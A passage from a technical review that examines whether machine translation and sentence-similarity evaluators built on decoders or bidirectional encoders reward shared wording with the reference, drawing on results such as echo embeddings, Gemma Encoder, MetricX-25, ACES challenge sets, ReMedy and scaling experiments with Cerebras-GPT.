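A decoder already uses the vector at position i − 1 to predict token i. Training it to predict a masked token i from that same vector keeps this arrangement while teaching it to use the words that come after the token. Weller and colleagues used the same method to retrain their decoders as encoders, with about five times as many tokens.

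Springer and colleagues kept the causal mask and fed each text in twice, a method they call echo embeddings. This gives the model access to later words without changing the direction of attention, whereas removing the mask would change both.

To check that the second copy picks up later context, Springer and colleagues compared an original sentence with two others that had the same first half. The second half of one paraphrased the original, and the second half of the other had a different meaning. When they averaged only the first-half vectors from the second copy, the paraphrase was usually closer to the original than the other sentence was, so information about the endings had reached the words at the beginning.

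This experiment comes closest, of those here, to measuring surface overlap. Repetition reduced the decoder's error most on the STS-B pair "The best thing you can do is to know your stuff" and "The best thing to do is to overcome the fussiness". People rated their similarity 0 out of 5, although the openings share most of their words. For untuned Mistral-7B with averaging, repetition raised the score on similarity tasks from 57.0 to 72.4.

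Most of that benefit disappears with tuning. Springer and colleagues tuned several versions of Mistral-7B on the same data, all with LoRA, and obtained these scores on similarity tasks:

| Version | Last token | Averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Causal mask | 82.0 | 81.5 |
| Causal mask, text repeated | 82.6 | 82.5 |
| Mask removed | 82.4 | Not reported |

Access to later words raised scores by 1.0 point with averaging and 0.5 with last-token pooling. A larger gain with averaging would be expected if the problem is that early tokens lack later context. However, both gains are small, and removing the mask entirely raised scores by only 0.4 with last-token pooling. These scores measure agreement with human ratings, so they show only that the mask did little harm to accuracy after tuning.

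Suganthan, Moiseev and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Decoder-Based Language Models for Diverse Encoder Downstream Tasks*, made the comparison most relevant to Kasahara and Kawahara's. They took Google's Gemma 2 decoders with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, added a small network that turns a pooled vector into a prediction, and tuned the result on a range of tasks. They varied the attention mask and the pooling but kept the pretrained weights and tuning data the same. They call the version with two-way attention Gemma Encoder, although it starts from the same weights as the decoder.

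STS-B was one of the tasks. These are the rank correlations with human ratings (Spearman's, multiplied by 100):

| Model | Averaging: causal | Averaging: two-way | Last token: causal | Last token: two-way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 90.7 | 92.4 | 92.1 | 92.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 91.7 | 91.5 | 92.4 | 92.4 |

With last-token pooling, removing the mask improved the smaller model by 0.3 points and did not improve the larger one. With averaging, it improved the smaller model by 1.7 points and made the larger one very slightly worse. The mask seems to matter mainly when the score depends on every token's vector, and even then the 9-billion-parameter model did not benefit from removing it on this dataset.

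The effect of removing the causal mask also depends on pooling in other tasks, often more strongly. On RTE, a small dataset similar to MNLI, the 2-billion-parameter model with averaging scored 61.0% with the mask and 87.3% without it. With last-token pooling, the scores were 86.6% and 88.8%. Suganthan and colleagues write that two-way attention during fine-tuning "dramatically improves performance", but this is true only of the causal models that did not use last-token pooling. Across the tasks of GLUE, a standard collection that includes STS-B, MNLI and RTE, the best two-way version beat the causal version with last-token pooling by 0.8 points at 2 billion parameters and 0.5 at 9 billion.

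Some of the remaining gaps may be noise. On MRPC, a test of whether two sentences are paraphrases, removing the mask with last-token pooling raised the smaller model's score by 2.1 points, or about nine of the 408 evaluation pairs. The paper also reports two MRPC scores for its best two-way 2B model, 91.6 in one table and 93.3 in another.

Suganthan and colleagues removed the causal mask without the special retraining used in *LLM2Vec*, and this did not hurt performance. The two findings are compatible because a model that has never used later tokens does badly with them at first, but tuning on labelled examples can be enough for it to adapt. *Encoder-Decoder Gemma* (2025) reports better text representations after a more extensive conversion, in which pretrained Gemma 2 decoders supply the weights for a bidirectional encoder and a causally masked decoder. This conversion changes too much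 of the model to show how much of the improvement comes from the direction of attention.

### What the STS-B scores imply

These results make the causal mask a weaker explanation for the accuracy gap that Kasahara and Kawahara found on STS-B. If scores and ratings are roughly normally distributed, the tau values of their largest decoder and RoBERTa correspond to Spearman correlations of about 0.87 and 0.91. The 2-billion-parameter Gemma decoder reached 0.92 with its causal mask in place and the same kind of pooling. The comparison is approximate, and the models may have been scored on different parts of the dataset, but a causal mask evidently doesn't prevent a decoder from matching a good encoder on this task.

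Gemma 2 is newer than Cerebras-GPT and has better pretraining. It also made its prediction from a single vector for the entire input, so it presumably read both sentences together, and the second sentence could attend to the first. Kasahara and Kawahara's decoder had to process each sentence alone. Either advantage could have made up for a handicap caused by the mask, so the comparison between the two versions of Gemma is more informative than the comparison with Cerebras-GPT.

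It would be tempting to conclude that two versions of a model with the same accuracy must also rely on overlap to the same degree. That doesn't follow. Given an evaluator's correlation with the labels, $\rho_{mg}$, and the labels' correlation with an overlap formula, $\rho_{go}$, the evaluator's own correlation with the formula can lie anywhere in the range

$$\rho_{mg}\,\rho_{go} \pm \sqrt{(1-\rho_{mg}^2)(1-\rho_{go}^2)}$$

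On STS-B, Kasahara and Kawahara's tau of 0.244 between the ratings and BLEU corresponds to a Spearman correlation of about 0.36. For an evaluator that scores 0.924 against the ratings, as Gemma does, the range is then

$$0.924 \times 0.36 \pm \sqrt{(1-0.924^2)(1-0.36^2)} \approx 0.33 \pm 0.36$$

or from about −0.02 to 0.69. The extremes are unrealistic, since at the upper end every error would have to follow BLEU perfectly. But smaller differences are quite possible. Two evaluators with this same accuracy and partial overlap correlations of 0.1 and 0.5 would have overlap correlations of 0.37 and 0.51. The first would be nearly unbiased and the second would have a clear preference for shared words, and nothing in a table of accuracies would distinguish them.

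STS-B is also the dataset on which Kasahara and Kawahara's decoders looked least biased. The large gap was on SICK, after tuning on STS-B. Suganthan and colleagues always tuned and tested on the same dataset, so their experiment can't show whether the mask makes a difference when an evaluator is used on a new kind of sentence pair.

### The construction of MetricX-25

MetricX-25, Google's evaluator for the 2025 WMT task, is a practical application of Gemma Encoder. Its designers describe it in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*. They built it in the following way:

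1. Start with the weights of Gemma 3 12B, a decoder trained on text in more than 140 languages.
2. Remove the causal mask, so that every token can attend to every other token. The designers did no extra pretraining to accustom the model to this.
3. Put the source, the reference and the candidate into a single input, along with the names of the languages and the type of score wanted. If there is no reference, leave it out.
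4. Average the vectors of all the tokens in the last layer.
5. Pass the average to a regression head, a small added network that outputs one number.
6. Tune the model on human labels in two stages, first on direct assessment scores and then on an equal mixture of direct assessment and MQM scores.

For an input of n tokens, with f as the regression head, the predicted score is

$$\hat{s} = f\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i\Big)$$

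The first stage uses only references and candidates, with labels from 2015 to 2023. In the second stage, every example includes the source because the MQM annotators worked from the source and never saw a reference. Some examples also include the reference.

Averaging suits two-way attention here because the candidate comes last in the input. With a causal mask, the average would include source and reference vectors that contained no information about the candidate. Two-way attention lets reference tokens attend to the candidate, so differences between the two texts can affect the vectors of both.

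The previous version, MetricX-24, used mT5, an encoder-decoder model of about the same size. The next table compares the two versions on 2024 data, with references available. The segment scores are the percentage of translation pairs that the evaluator ordered or tied correctly. The system scores measure how well it compared whole translation systems, accounting for how certain the human comparison was.

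| | English to German | English to Spanish | Japanese to Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segments: MetricX-24 | 53.2 | 68.5 | 53.9 |
| Segments: MetricX-25 | 55.5 | 69.1 | 57.7 |
| Systems: MetricX-24 | 87.4 | 79.9 | 89.7 |
| Systems: MetricX-25 | 85.8 | 77.0 | 92.0 |

The new version was better at the segment level in all three language pairs, but at the system level it improved only for Japanese to Chinese. Its designers suggest that Gemma 3 is better at Japanese or Chinese than mT5. They had the resources for only one training run per experiment, so some of the smaller differences may not be reliable.

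This result does not show that two-way attention is better, because the encoder half of mT5 already had it, so both versions could attend to the candidate in both directions. The pretrained model, input format and training procedure also changed. Isolating the effect of the causal mask would require training a version of MetricX-25 that kept it, preferably with last-token pooling to make the comparison fair. The designers report no such version.

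The same team did use a decoder for the related task of marking the errors in a translation. They tuned a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and kept its causal mask, since the model has to write out each error it finds. On the 2024 data, this decoder scored 20.3 on average, against 20.5 for XCOMET-XXL, a strong encoder-only evaluator. The models differ in size and training, but the result gives little reason to think that a causal mask makes a tuned evaluator much worse.

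MetricX-25 seems to use an encoder for the sake of accuracy. A model that only has to output a number doesn't need the causal mask, and Gemma Encoder had done slightly better without it. The designers do not mention surface overlap as a reason or report correlations with BLEU or edit distance for any version.

If MetricX-25 were found to rely little on shared wording, either its attention mask or its training data could be the reason. The data includes synthetic examples of bad translations, some of which leave out part of the source. A truncated translation can still have a high BLEU score, so training on low scores for such examples could teach an evaluator to rely less on overlap, whether its attention is causal or bidirectional.

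## Do bidirectional encoders also reward shared words?

Evaluators built on bidirectional encoders give higher scores to texts that share words with the reference, even after controlling for human ratings of meaning, so the bias doesn't require one-way attention. The effect varies about threefold in strength between evaluators that use similar encoders, so the method of comparison and the training data must matter a great deal. The evidence comes from a regression study and from challenge sets in which the worse text shares more words with the reference.

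### Separating overlap from meaning

In 2021, two years before Kasahara and Kawahara's paper, Kaster, Zhao and Eger (2021), in *Global Explainability of BERT-Based Evaluation Metrics by Disentangling along Linguistic Factors*, tried to explain evaluators' scores with a linear regression. For two texts x and y, they modelled an evaluator's score as

$$m(x,y) = \alpha \cdot \text{sem}(x,y) + \beta \cdot \text{syn}(x,y) + \gamma \cdot \text{lex}(x,y) + \delta \cdot \text{mor}(x,y) + \epsilon$$

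where ε is the part that the four factors leave unexplained. They measured the factors as follows:

- **Meaning (sem)** is the human label: a direct assessment score for translations, or a similarity rating for STS-B.
- **Syntax (syn)** compares the grammatical structure of the two sentences. A parser turns each one into a tree, and the program counts the edits needed to turn one tree into the other, ignoring the words themselves. The score is 1 minus this count divided by the combined length of the sentences.
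- **Lexical overlap (lex)** is BLEU restricted to single words, so word order has no effect on it.
- **Morphology (mor)** is the cosine similarity between the average word vectors of the two sentences. Kaster and colleagues first adjusted the vectors so that words with the same grammatical form, such as two past participles, were closer together.

All the variables are standardised, so a γ of 0.61 means that if two text pairs are equal on the other three factors, the one with one standard deviation more overlap has a predicted score 0.61 standard deviations higher. γ controls for the human labels, as a partial overlap correlation does, and also for syntax and morphology.

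The data were 8,595 translations into English from WMT 2015 to 2017 and 5,749 sentence pairs from STS-B. These are the weights for six evaluators based on BERT:

| Evaluator | How it compares the texts | WMT: meaning | WMT: overlap | STS-B: meaning | STS-B: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoverScore | Best overall matching of word vectors | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| BERTScore | Matches each word to the most similar one | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.12 | 0.67 |
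| SBERT-WK | Cosine of sentence vectors that combine several layers | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| BLEURT | Regression tuned on translation ratings | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.19 |
| mSBERT | Cosine of multilingual sentence vectors | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.93 | 0.04 |
| SBERT | Cosine of sentence vectors tuned on inference data | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.73 | 0.14 |

On the WMT data, BERTScore weights overlap more than twice as heavily as meaning, while BLEURT and SBERT weight meaning more heavily. BERTScore's overlap weight is 2.8 times SBERT's, although both use BERT-type encoders with two-way attention.

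BERTScore and MoverScore compare word vectors from a model not tuned for the task, and a word's vector usually resembles the vector of the same word in another sentence. SBERT is a version of BERT tuned on sentence pairs labelled by whether one sentence follows from the other. Such data can include contradictory pairs that share most of their words, which may have taught the model that shared words don't guarantee a shared meaning.

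Much like Kasahara and Kawahara's decoders, SBERT processes each text separately and takes the cosine of the two vectors. It has the lowest overlap weight on WMT, so comparing texts this way doesn't by itself lead to heavy reliance on shared words. But how an evaluator forms the sentence vector can make a large difference. On STS-B, SBERT-WK, a variant that gives BERT's layers different weights, has more than double SBERT's overlap weight and about a third of its weight for meaning.

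The multilingual model mSBERT was trained on STS data, so its weight of 0.93 for meaning on that data mostly reflects overfitting, as Kaster and colleagues point out. BLEURT's training data probably included some of the WMT ratings in this test, so its weight of 0.48 for meaning may also be too high.

The morphology factor partly measures overlap, because two sentences with the same words have the same average word vector. On WMT, SBERT's morphology weight is 0.22 and BERTScore's is about zero. Raising both overlap and morphology by one standard deviation would raise BERTScore by 0.60 and SBERT by 0.44, a much smaller difference than the one between their overlap weights. On STS-B, however, the same calculation gives 0.73 for BERTScore and only 0.08 for SBERT.

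Weights can change when the regression includes another factor. Kaster and colleagues also tested reference-free evaluators, translating the non-English text with Google Translate to measure a candidate's overlap with a source in another language. For Chinese to English, XMoverScore, a cross-lingual relative of MoverScore, had an overlap weight of 0.40. Adding a factor for how well the evaluator scores correct translations in general lowered that weight to 0.18 and raised the explained variance from 39% to 68%. The weights are therefore better for comparing evaluators under one set of factors than for measuring bias in absolute terms.

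Kaster and colleagues tested no decoders, so their results can't show whether decoders rely on overlap more than encoders do. But the results do show that two encoder-based evaluators can differ from each other as much as any encoder and decoder appeared to differ in Kasahara and Kawahara's experiment.

### Making overlap and meaning conflict

In ordinary data, overlap and meaning usually favour the same text, and a correlation has to separate their effects statistically. A challenge set makes them conflict. Kaster and colleagues used groups of three sentences:

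- **A**, the anchor: "Later in 2014, Dassault Systèmes was bought by Quintiq."
- **B**, a paraphrase with less overlap: "Dassault Systèmes was bought in 2014 by Quintiq."
- **C**, a sentence with more overlap but a different meaning: "In 2014, Quintiq was bought by Dassault Systèmes."

A good evaluator should score B as closer to A than C is. The regression gives a rough prediction of when it will fail. If we ignore syntax and morphology, the difference between the two scores is

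$$m(A,B) - m(A,C) \approx \alpha\,\Delta_{\text{sem}} - \gamma\,\Delta_{\text{lex}}$$

where the first Δ is B's advantage in meaning and the second is C's advantage in overlap, both in standard deviations. The evaluator gets the comparison wrong when C's advantage in overlap is more than α/γ times B's advantage in meaning. With the WMT weights, α/γ is 0.44 for BERTScore, 1.6 for BLEURT and 1.7 for SBERT. A fairly small advantage in overlap is enough to mislead BERTScore, whereas SBERT needs a much larger one.

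Kaster and colleagues used two datasets. The first has 1,452 triples built from German sentences in WMT 2019. The B sentences are rewordings by professional translators, who changed the wording as thoroughly as they could without changing the meaning. A program made the C sentences by shuffling the nouns in A, and Google Translate put everything into English. The average word overlap is 0.49 between A and B and 0.99 between A and C. The second dataset has 100 triples from PAWS, a collection of English sentence pairs that have similar words but often different meanings. Its averages are 0.84 and 0.94.

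On the first dataset, the evaluators clearly scored C higher. On PAWS, they scored B slightly higher on average. On that dataset, BERTScore and MoverScore favoured C more than SBERT and mSBERT did, as the regression weights would predict. Kaster and colleagues plot the distributions of scores but do not report how often each evaluator failed.

I put less weight on the first result than they do. One of its anchors is "Shark injures 13-year-old on lobster dive in California", and the shuffled version ends with "on dive lobster in California". This is bad English, but a reader can still tell that a shark injured a teenager, so it isn't obviously further from the anchor in meaning than a loose paraphrase. The PAWS sentences reverse meaning more cleanly, but B and C differ little in overlap, and there are only 100 triples.

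Good test items of this kind are hard to generate automatically. Leiter and colleagues found that existing techniques for attacking language models were unsuitable for exposing weaknesses in evaluators because the techniques often changed the meaning of the text, in which case a low score could be correct.

### Synonyms and near-copies in ACES

*ACES* (Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou, 2022) applies the same idea to machine translation in a much larger collection of 36,476 examples, which span 146 language pairs and 68 kinds of error. Each example has a source, a reference, a good translation and an incorrect one, and the evaluator scores both translations. The result for a set of examples has the same formula as Kendall's tau without ties, but C is now the number of examples in which the good translation gets the higher score, and D is the number of the rest, including ties. An evaluator that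 is right in a share p of the examples therefore gets a result of 2p − 1. One that gave every translation the same score would get −1.

The most direct test of reliance on wording uses real machine translation errors that Amrhein and colleagues corrected by hand in two ways. In one example, the reference describes a dinosaur with "claws like the Velociraptor", and the incorrect translation has "crumbs" instead of "claws". One correct translation uses "claws", as the reference does, and the other uses "talons". An evaluator that judged meaning should do equally well with either.

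These are the average changes in score when the good translation used the synonym, along with results from the following year. The averages leave out BLEU and other plain overlap formulas.

| Error in the incorrect translation | Reference-based, 2022 | Reference-free, 2022 | Reference-based, 2023 | Reference-free, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated word, like "crumbs" | −0.22 | +0.04 | −0.32 | +0.06 |
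| Overly literal translation | −0.32 | +0.12 | −0.22 | 0.00 |
| Untranslated word | −0.44 | +0.03 | −0.44 | −0.03 |

In 2022, the reference-based evaluators' losses were equivalent to 11, 16 and 22 percentage points of accuracy. Word rarity does not seem to be the main cause. Synonyms are often rarer words, which an evaluator might score lower, but the reference-free evaluators did no worse with synonyms.

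The 2023 figures come from a second paper called *ACES* (Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou, 2023), which repeats the analysis with that year's WMT entries. The losses for hallucinations and literal translations are the 2022 figures swapped. This could be a coincidence or a labelling mistake in one of the papers, but the pattern is the same either way.

Another part of ACES uses adversarial paraphrases from a multilingual version of PAWS. In one example, the reference says that a man spoke "in Oslo in 1932 and in 1936 in Zurich". The incorrect translation swaps the two cities but otherwise keeps most of the reference's wording, while the good one rephrases the whole sentence. In 2022, reference-based evaluators averaged 0.05 on this set, or about 52% accuracy, and reference-free evaluators averaged 0.23, or about 62%. In 2023 the averages were 0.05 and 0.27. Evaluators had considerable difficulty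 with these sentences even without a reference, and using one made them less accurate.

ACES also varies the amount of overlap in steps. In one group of examples, the source names Michael Jackson, Prince and Madonna as influences on an album, and the incorrect translation replaces Madonna with "Garza". At the easiest level, the two translations are identical apart from the name. At the next level, the incorrect translation copies the reference except for the wrong name, while the good one has slightly different wording. At the hardest level, the good translation has very different wording: "The record was influenced by Madonna, Prince, and Michael Jackson though." Both groups of evaluators scored lower at each harder level, but the reference-based evaluators' scores fell much more steeply.

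Nearly all the neural evaluators in the 2022 round used bidirectional encoders, though MetricX used mT5, an encoder-decoder. Both groups contain the same types of model, so the direction of attention can't explain the difference between them. Access to the reference is the more likely explanation.

Challenge sets like these can show directly that overlap outweighs meaning when the two conflict, which overlap correlations can't. But challenge sets don't show how often the two conflict in practice. An evaluator could fail on every adversarial paraphrase and still rank ordinary translations well if translation systems seldom make errors like swapping Oslo and Zurich.

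### Decoders on the same tests

Two other categories in ACES, overtranslation and undertranslation, put overlap in conflict with accuracy. The incorrect translation is the reference with one noun replaced by a more specific or more general term, and the good translation is a paraphrase. The evaluator has to score the paraphrase above the near-copy.

Tan and Monz (2025), in *ReMedy*, make it possible to compare decoders with encoders on these categories. They tuned Gemma 2 decoders on human preferences between pairs of translations. The next table combines their results for ReMedy with those that Amrhein and colleagues reported in 2022:

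| Evaluator | Type of model | Reference? | Overtranslation | Undertranslation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | None | Yes | −0.84 | −0.86 |
| BERTScore | Encoder | Yes | −0.11 | −0.19 |
| BLEURT-20 | Encoder | Yes | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| COMET-20 | Encoder | Yes | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| COMET-QE | Encoder | No | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| COMET-22 | Encoder | Yes | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| COMETKiwi | Encoder | No | 0.74 | 0.57 |
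| ReMedy, 2B | Decoder | Yes | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| ReMedy, 9B | Decoder | Yes | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| ReMedy, 9B | Decoder | No | 0.81 | 0.59 |

The encoders range from worse than chance to about 87% correct on overtranslation. As in the regression, BERTScore looks more dependent on overlap than BLEURT. COMET-QE was trained in much the same way as COMET-20 but has no reference, and it scores over 0.3 higher in both categories. Two years later, the gap between COMET-22 and its reference-free counterpart COMETKiwi was only 0.05 and 0.04. Developers had evidently found ways to make reference-based encoders less vulnerable to near-copies. (In the 2023 round, a baseline called COMET-22 scored only 0.50 and 0.26. The organisers may have run a simpler version, since the 2022 entry combined several models.)

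ReMedy does at least as well as the best encoders. Like Kasahara and Kawahara's evaluator, it takes its score from the decoder's last token, and Tan and Monz do not mention removing the causal mask. The 9-billion-parameter version can run without a reference, using the same weights. If it relied heavily on shared words, removing the reference should have improved its performance, but performance barely changed. This is good evidence that a tuned decoder can avoid being misled by a near-copy of the reference.

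ReMedy is much larger than the COMET models and was trained differently, so this isn't a controlled comparison of decoders with encoders. Tan and Monz also trained a version on the encoder XLM-R with the same method as ReMedy, but they report only its agreement with human labels on WMT data, not its ACES results.

These categories have flaws too. A program chose the replacement nouns from a dictionary. In one example, the supposedly incorrect translation changes "John's son" to "John's male offspring", which is awkward but hardly an error in meaning.

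For an overall comparison, Amrhein and colleagues combine ten categories into an ACES-Score, which runs from −29.1 to 29.1. Decoder-based evaluators vary enormously on it:

| Evaluator | How it uses the decoder | ACES-Score |
|---|---|---|
| Embed_Llama | Cosine of untuned Llama 2 embeddings | 1.05 |
| GEMBA-MQM | Prompts GPT-4 to find errors | 6.42 |
| GEMBA-ESA | Prompts GPT-4.1 | 10.41 |
| ReMedy, 2B | Tuned on human preferences | 17.74 |
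| ReMedy, 9B | Tuned on human preferences | 19.90 |

For comparison, in the 2023 round BLEU scored −2.86, chrF 3.73, BERTScore 9.72 and COMETKiwi 17.95. The GPT-4.1 result comes from *LocQE* (2026), a paper on evaluating the translation of software and similar products. Embed_Llama was inspired by Word2vec, which gives each word a fixed vector. If it used only Llama's input embeddings, attention played no part in its scores.

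The prompted judges' scores may be low partly because ties count as wrong answers, and a judge that finds no error in either translation will give both the same score. *Machine Translation Meta Evaluation through Translation Accuracy Challenge Sets* (Moghe, Fazla and colleagues, 2025) found that prompted models from three families did worse on ACES than string-matching formulas. Without a reference, the models' scores were negative in every category. Reliance on overlap would not explain those negative scores, since the models had no reference to match.

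The ACES-Score is also a poor measure of overlap bias because it covers errors such as bad punctuation and output in the wrong language. Fine-tuning can change it drastically without changing the architecture. In *LocQE*, fine-tuning COMETKiwi on company data lowered its ACES-Score from 17.94 to between 17.24 and 3.67, depending on the training method. On ordinary WMT data, the accuracy of the same fine-tuned versions ranged only from 63.9% to 67.8%.

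Moghe and colleagues also released Span-ACES, which marks where each error is. The marks help show whether an evaluator detected the error or picked the right translation for some other reason. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) tests prompted models on a cleaned version. The best of three, Mistral-Large with an improved prompt, reached an F1 score (a combined measure of missed errors and false alarms) of 0.34 to 0.39 on accuracy errors when the marked span had to match exactly. It reached 0.57 to 0.60 when the span could be off by up to three words or word pieces on each side.

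### What evaluators lose without a reference

The simplest way to stop an evaluator from matching the reference's wording is to remove the reference. The evaluator must then rely on the source, which many reference-based evaluators make little use of even when it is in their input.

ACES tests this with ambiguous references. For example, a German source has "die Bäckerin", a female baker, while the English reference has only "the baker". One candidate translation has "the female baker" and the other "the male baker". Both overlap equally with the reference, so only the source shows which is correct. Across several sets of such examples in 2022, COMET-22 averaged 0.33 and the other six reference-based evaluators averaged 0.10 or less. COMETKiwi, which does not use a reference, averaged 0.67.

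But some reference-free evaluators reward overlap with the source, giving a high score to a candidate that copies it without translating it. In the category for untranslated text, the reference-free UniTE-src scored −0.46, while its reference-based counterpart, UniTE-ref, scored 0.41. Amrhein and colleagues explain that a copy of the source has the same vector as the source, so an evaluator that measures similarity between the two will find a perfect match. The 9-billion-parameter ReMedy model also scored lower in this category without a reference, falling from 0.70 to 0.39.

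Scores may also be related to wording when the evaluator uses no reference. In regressions by Kaster and colleagues that used human ratings comparing the candidate with the source, overlap had a larger weight than meaning for all five reference-free evaluators tested, in both German-English and Chinese-English. Overlap was measured against Google's translation of the source, so these evaluators may favour conventional, literal wording. This evidence is weak because the regressions explained only 14% to 41% of the variance.

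One compromise is to train a single model to work both with and without a reference, as was done with XCOMET, an encoder-based evaluator from 2023. Its ensemble version averaged 0.57 on that year's ambiguous examples with a reference available, compared with 0.05 for COMET-22. Amrhein and colleagues suspect that the mixed training taught XCOMET to use the source, but it is also larger than COMET-22 and differs in other ways.

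### Changing the references, the training or the combination

Amrhein and colleagues recommended in 2022 that developers train evaluators with more varied references. In 2023 they added that training data should include paraphrases and that the loss should explicitly discourage reliance on overlap. They did not test any of these proposals.

Paraphrased references could help during both scoring and training. In scoring, a second reference containing "talons" would reduce the penalty for a candidate that uses that word instead of "claws". In training, pairs with high human ratings and few shared words would make overlap a less useful predictor. Including pairs with low ratings and many shared words would also be sensible, since paraphrases alone might train an evaluator to accept different wording but not to penalize a candidate that swaps two cities.

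The idea of a loss that discourages overlap has some support from summarisation, where Durmus and colleagues improved an evaluator's rankings by removing information about copying from its internal representation. ReMedy's loss might have a similar effect, although Tan and Monz did not design it for this purpose. For a better translation y⁺ and a worse one y⁻ of the same source, with human scores h⁺ and h⁻, the main term is

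$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(y^+) - r(y^-) - (h^+ - h^-)\big)$$

where r is the evaluator's score and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Whenever raters favoured the translation with fewer words in common with the reference, this loss penalises an evaluator that ranks the two by overlap. A test of the explanation would be to train the same model with ordinary regression and compare the two on ACES.

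Combining evaluators is the remedy that has been measured most. Kaster and colleagues averaged BERTScore with mSBERT, which relies less on overlap. Over seven language pairs, the combination's correlation with human ratings was on average 8% higher than that of the better evaluator alone. For reference-free evaluation, averaging XMoverScore with mSBERT improved the correlation by 13%. Combining evaluators that had similar weights helped less, and mSBERT combined with LaBSE, another sentence-vector method, did 3% worse than the better of the two.

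Averaging BERTScore with mSBERT reduces BERTScore's overlap bias but does not remove it. Because the regression is linear, the average of two standardised scores has weights proportional to the averages of their weights. On WMT, those averages are 0.43 for overlap and 0.34 for meaning, so overlap would still have the larger weight, though by much less than in BERTScore alone. The gain in accuracy probably comes partly from this reduced bias and partly from errors that cancel out.

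It is less obvious why one would add overlap formulas to a neural evaluator, since they give it more information about wording. *BLEU Meets COMET* (2023) tests several versions of this approach. Only two variants beat plain COMET's ACES-Score of 9.83. One took word-level tags as extra input and scored 10.34, and the other was trained on augmented data and scored 11.70.

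## Does reliance on surface overlap fall as models grow?

In the 2023 experiment, reliance on surface overlap fell slightly and unevenly as models grew. All eight overlap correlations were lower for the largest decoder (6.7 billion parameters) than for the smallest (111 million), by between 0.001 and 0.090. Kasahara and Kawahara concluded that larger decoders capture more of the meaning. That is probably true, but on SICK the 60-fold increase in size closed less than a tenth of the gap to RoBERTa. The best decoder-based evaluators now agree with human raters more closely than the best encoders do. It is still an open question whether they also rely less on shared wording, because their developers report how well they agree with human raters but not with BLEU.

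### From 111 million to 6.7 billion parameters

These are the overlap correlations (Kendall's tau) for the six tuned Cerebras-GPT models:

| Test set and formula | 111M | 256M | 590M | 1.3B | 2.7B | 6.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT20, BLEU | 0.213 | 0.192 | 0.187 | 0.175 | 0.178 | 0.181 |
| WMT21, BLEU | 0.212 | 0.216 | 0.211 | 0.225 | 0.231 | 0.205 |
| STS-B, BLEU | 0.281 | 0.292 | 0.268 | 0.277 | 0.263 | 0.259 |
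| SICK, BLEU | 0.553 | 0.553 | 0.559 | 0.545 | 0.549 | 0.552 |
| WMT20, edit distance | 0.491 | 0.455 | 0.432 | 0.425 | 0.428 | 0.441 |
| WMT21, edit distance | 0.612 | 0.615 | 0.583 | 0.574 | 0.567 | 0.522 |
| STS-B, edit distance | 0.077 | 0.081 | 0.087 | 0.096 | 0.058 | 0.068 |
| SICK, edit distance | 0.491 | 0.486 | 0.487 | 0.483 | 0.478 | 0.472 |

Across the table's 40 steps from one model size to the next, the correlation falls in 21, rises in 18 and stays the same in one.

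Only the correlations with edit distance on WMT21 and SICK decline almost steadily, with one tiny rise in each row. Six numbers in random order would come that close to a steady decline less than 1% of the time (6 of the 720 possible orders), so these two trends are probably real for this family of models. On WMT20, both correlations fall until 1.3 billion parameters and then rise again. The correlation with BLEU on WMT21 climbs to 0.231 at 2.7 billion and then drops to 0.205, the lowest value in its row. Without that last model, the correlation would appear to grow with model size. On SICK, the correlation with BLEU hardly changes.

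### Accuracy and the mistakes shared with BLEU

An overlap correlation can fall because an evaluator understands more or because its scores have become noisier. Accuracy helps to tell these apart. The same models had the following Kendall's tau with the human labels:

| Test set | 111M | 256M | 590M | 1.3B | 2.7B | 6.7B | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT20 | 0.589 | 0.634 | 0.654 | 0.663 | 0.671 | 0.665 | 0.699 |
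| WMT21 | 0.362 | 0.378 | 0.371 | 0.383 | 0.377 | 0.370 | 0.391 |
| STS-B | 0.540 | 0.585 | 0.616 | 0.625 | 0.661 | 0.681 | 0.737 |
| SICK | 0.425 | 0.462 | 0.486 | 0.483 | 0.512 | 0.530 | 0.658 |

Accuracy on the similarity tasks was still rising at 6.7 billion parameters, but on translation it levelled off by 1.3 or 2.7 billion. Noisy labels can't fully explain the ceiling on WMT20, since RoBERTa did better on the same items.

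Noise is therefore a poor explanation for the falling correlations, at least where accuracy rose. Partial overlap correlation, which allows for the labels, gives a better idea of how much the decoders changed. These values are again new arithmetic on the published taus:

| Test set and formula | 111M decoder | 6.7B decoder | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMT20, BLEU | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| WMT21, BLEU | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
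| STS-B, BLEU | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| SICK, BLEU | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| WMT20, edit distance | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| WMT21, edit distance | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| STS-B, edit distance | 0.03 | 0.01 | −0.03 |
| SICK, edit distance | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.11 |

As the decoders grew, their partial correlation with BLEU on STS-B fell by about 0.05, while the ordinary correlation fell by only 0.022. The ordinary correlation hid part of the improvement because the labels themselves correlate with BLEU, and a more accurate evaluator reproduces more of that correlation. The largest decoder's gap to RoBERTa was less than half the smallest decoder's. But the improvement did not carry over to SICK, a dataset the models were not tuned on.

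The claim about meaning is also easiest to check on SICK. If we ignore ties, we can use the three taus to calculate each model's accuracy on the pairs that BLEU ordered wrongly. From the smallest decoder to the largest, accuracy on these pairs was 40%, 43%, 44%, 45%, 47% and 48%. It rose with every increase in size, even though the correlation with BLEU stayed flat. On the pairs that BLEU ordered correctly, accuracy rose from 86% to 90%.

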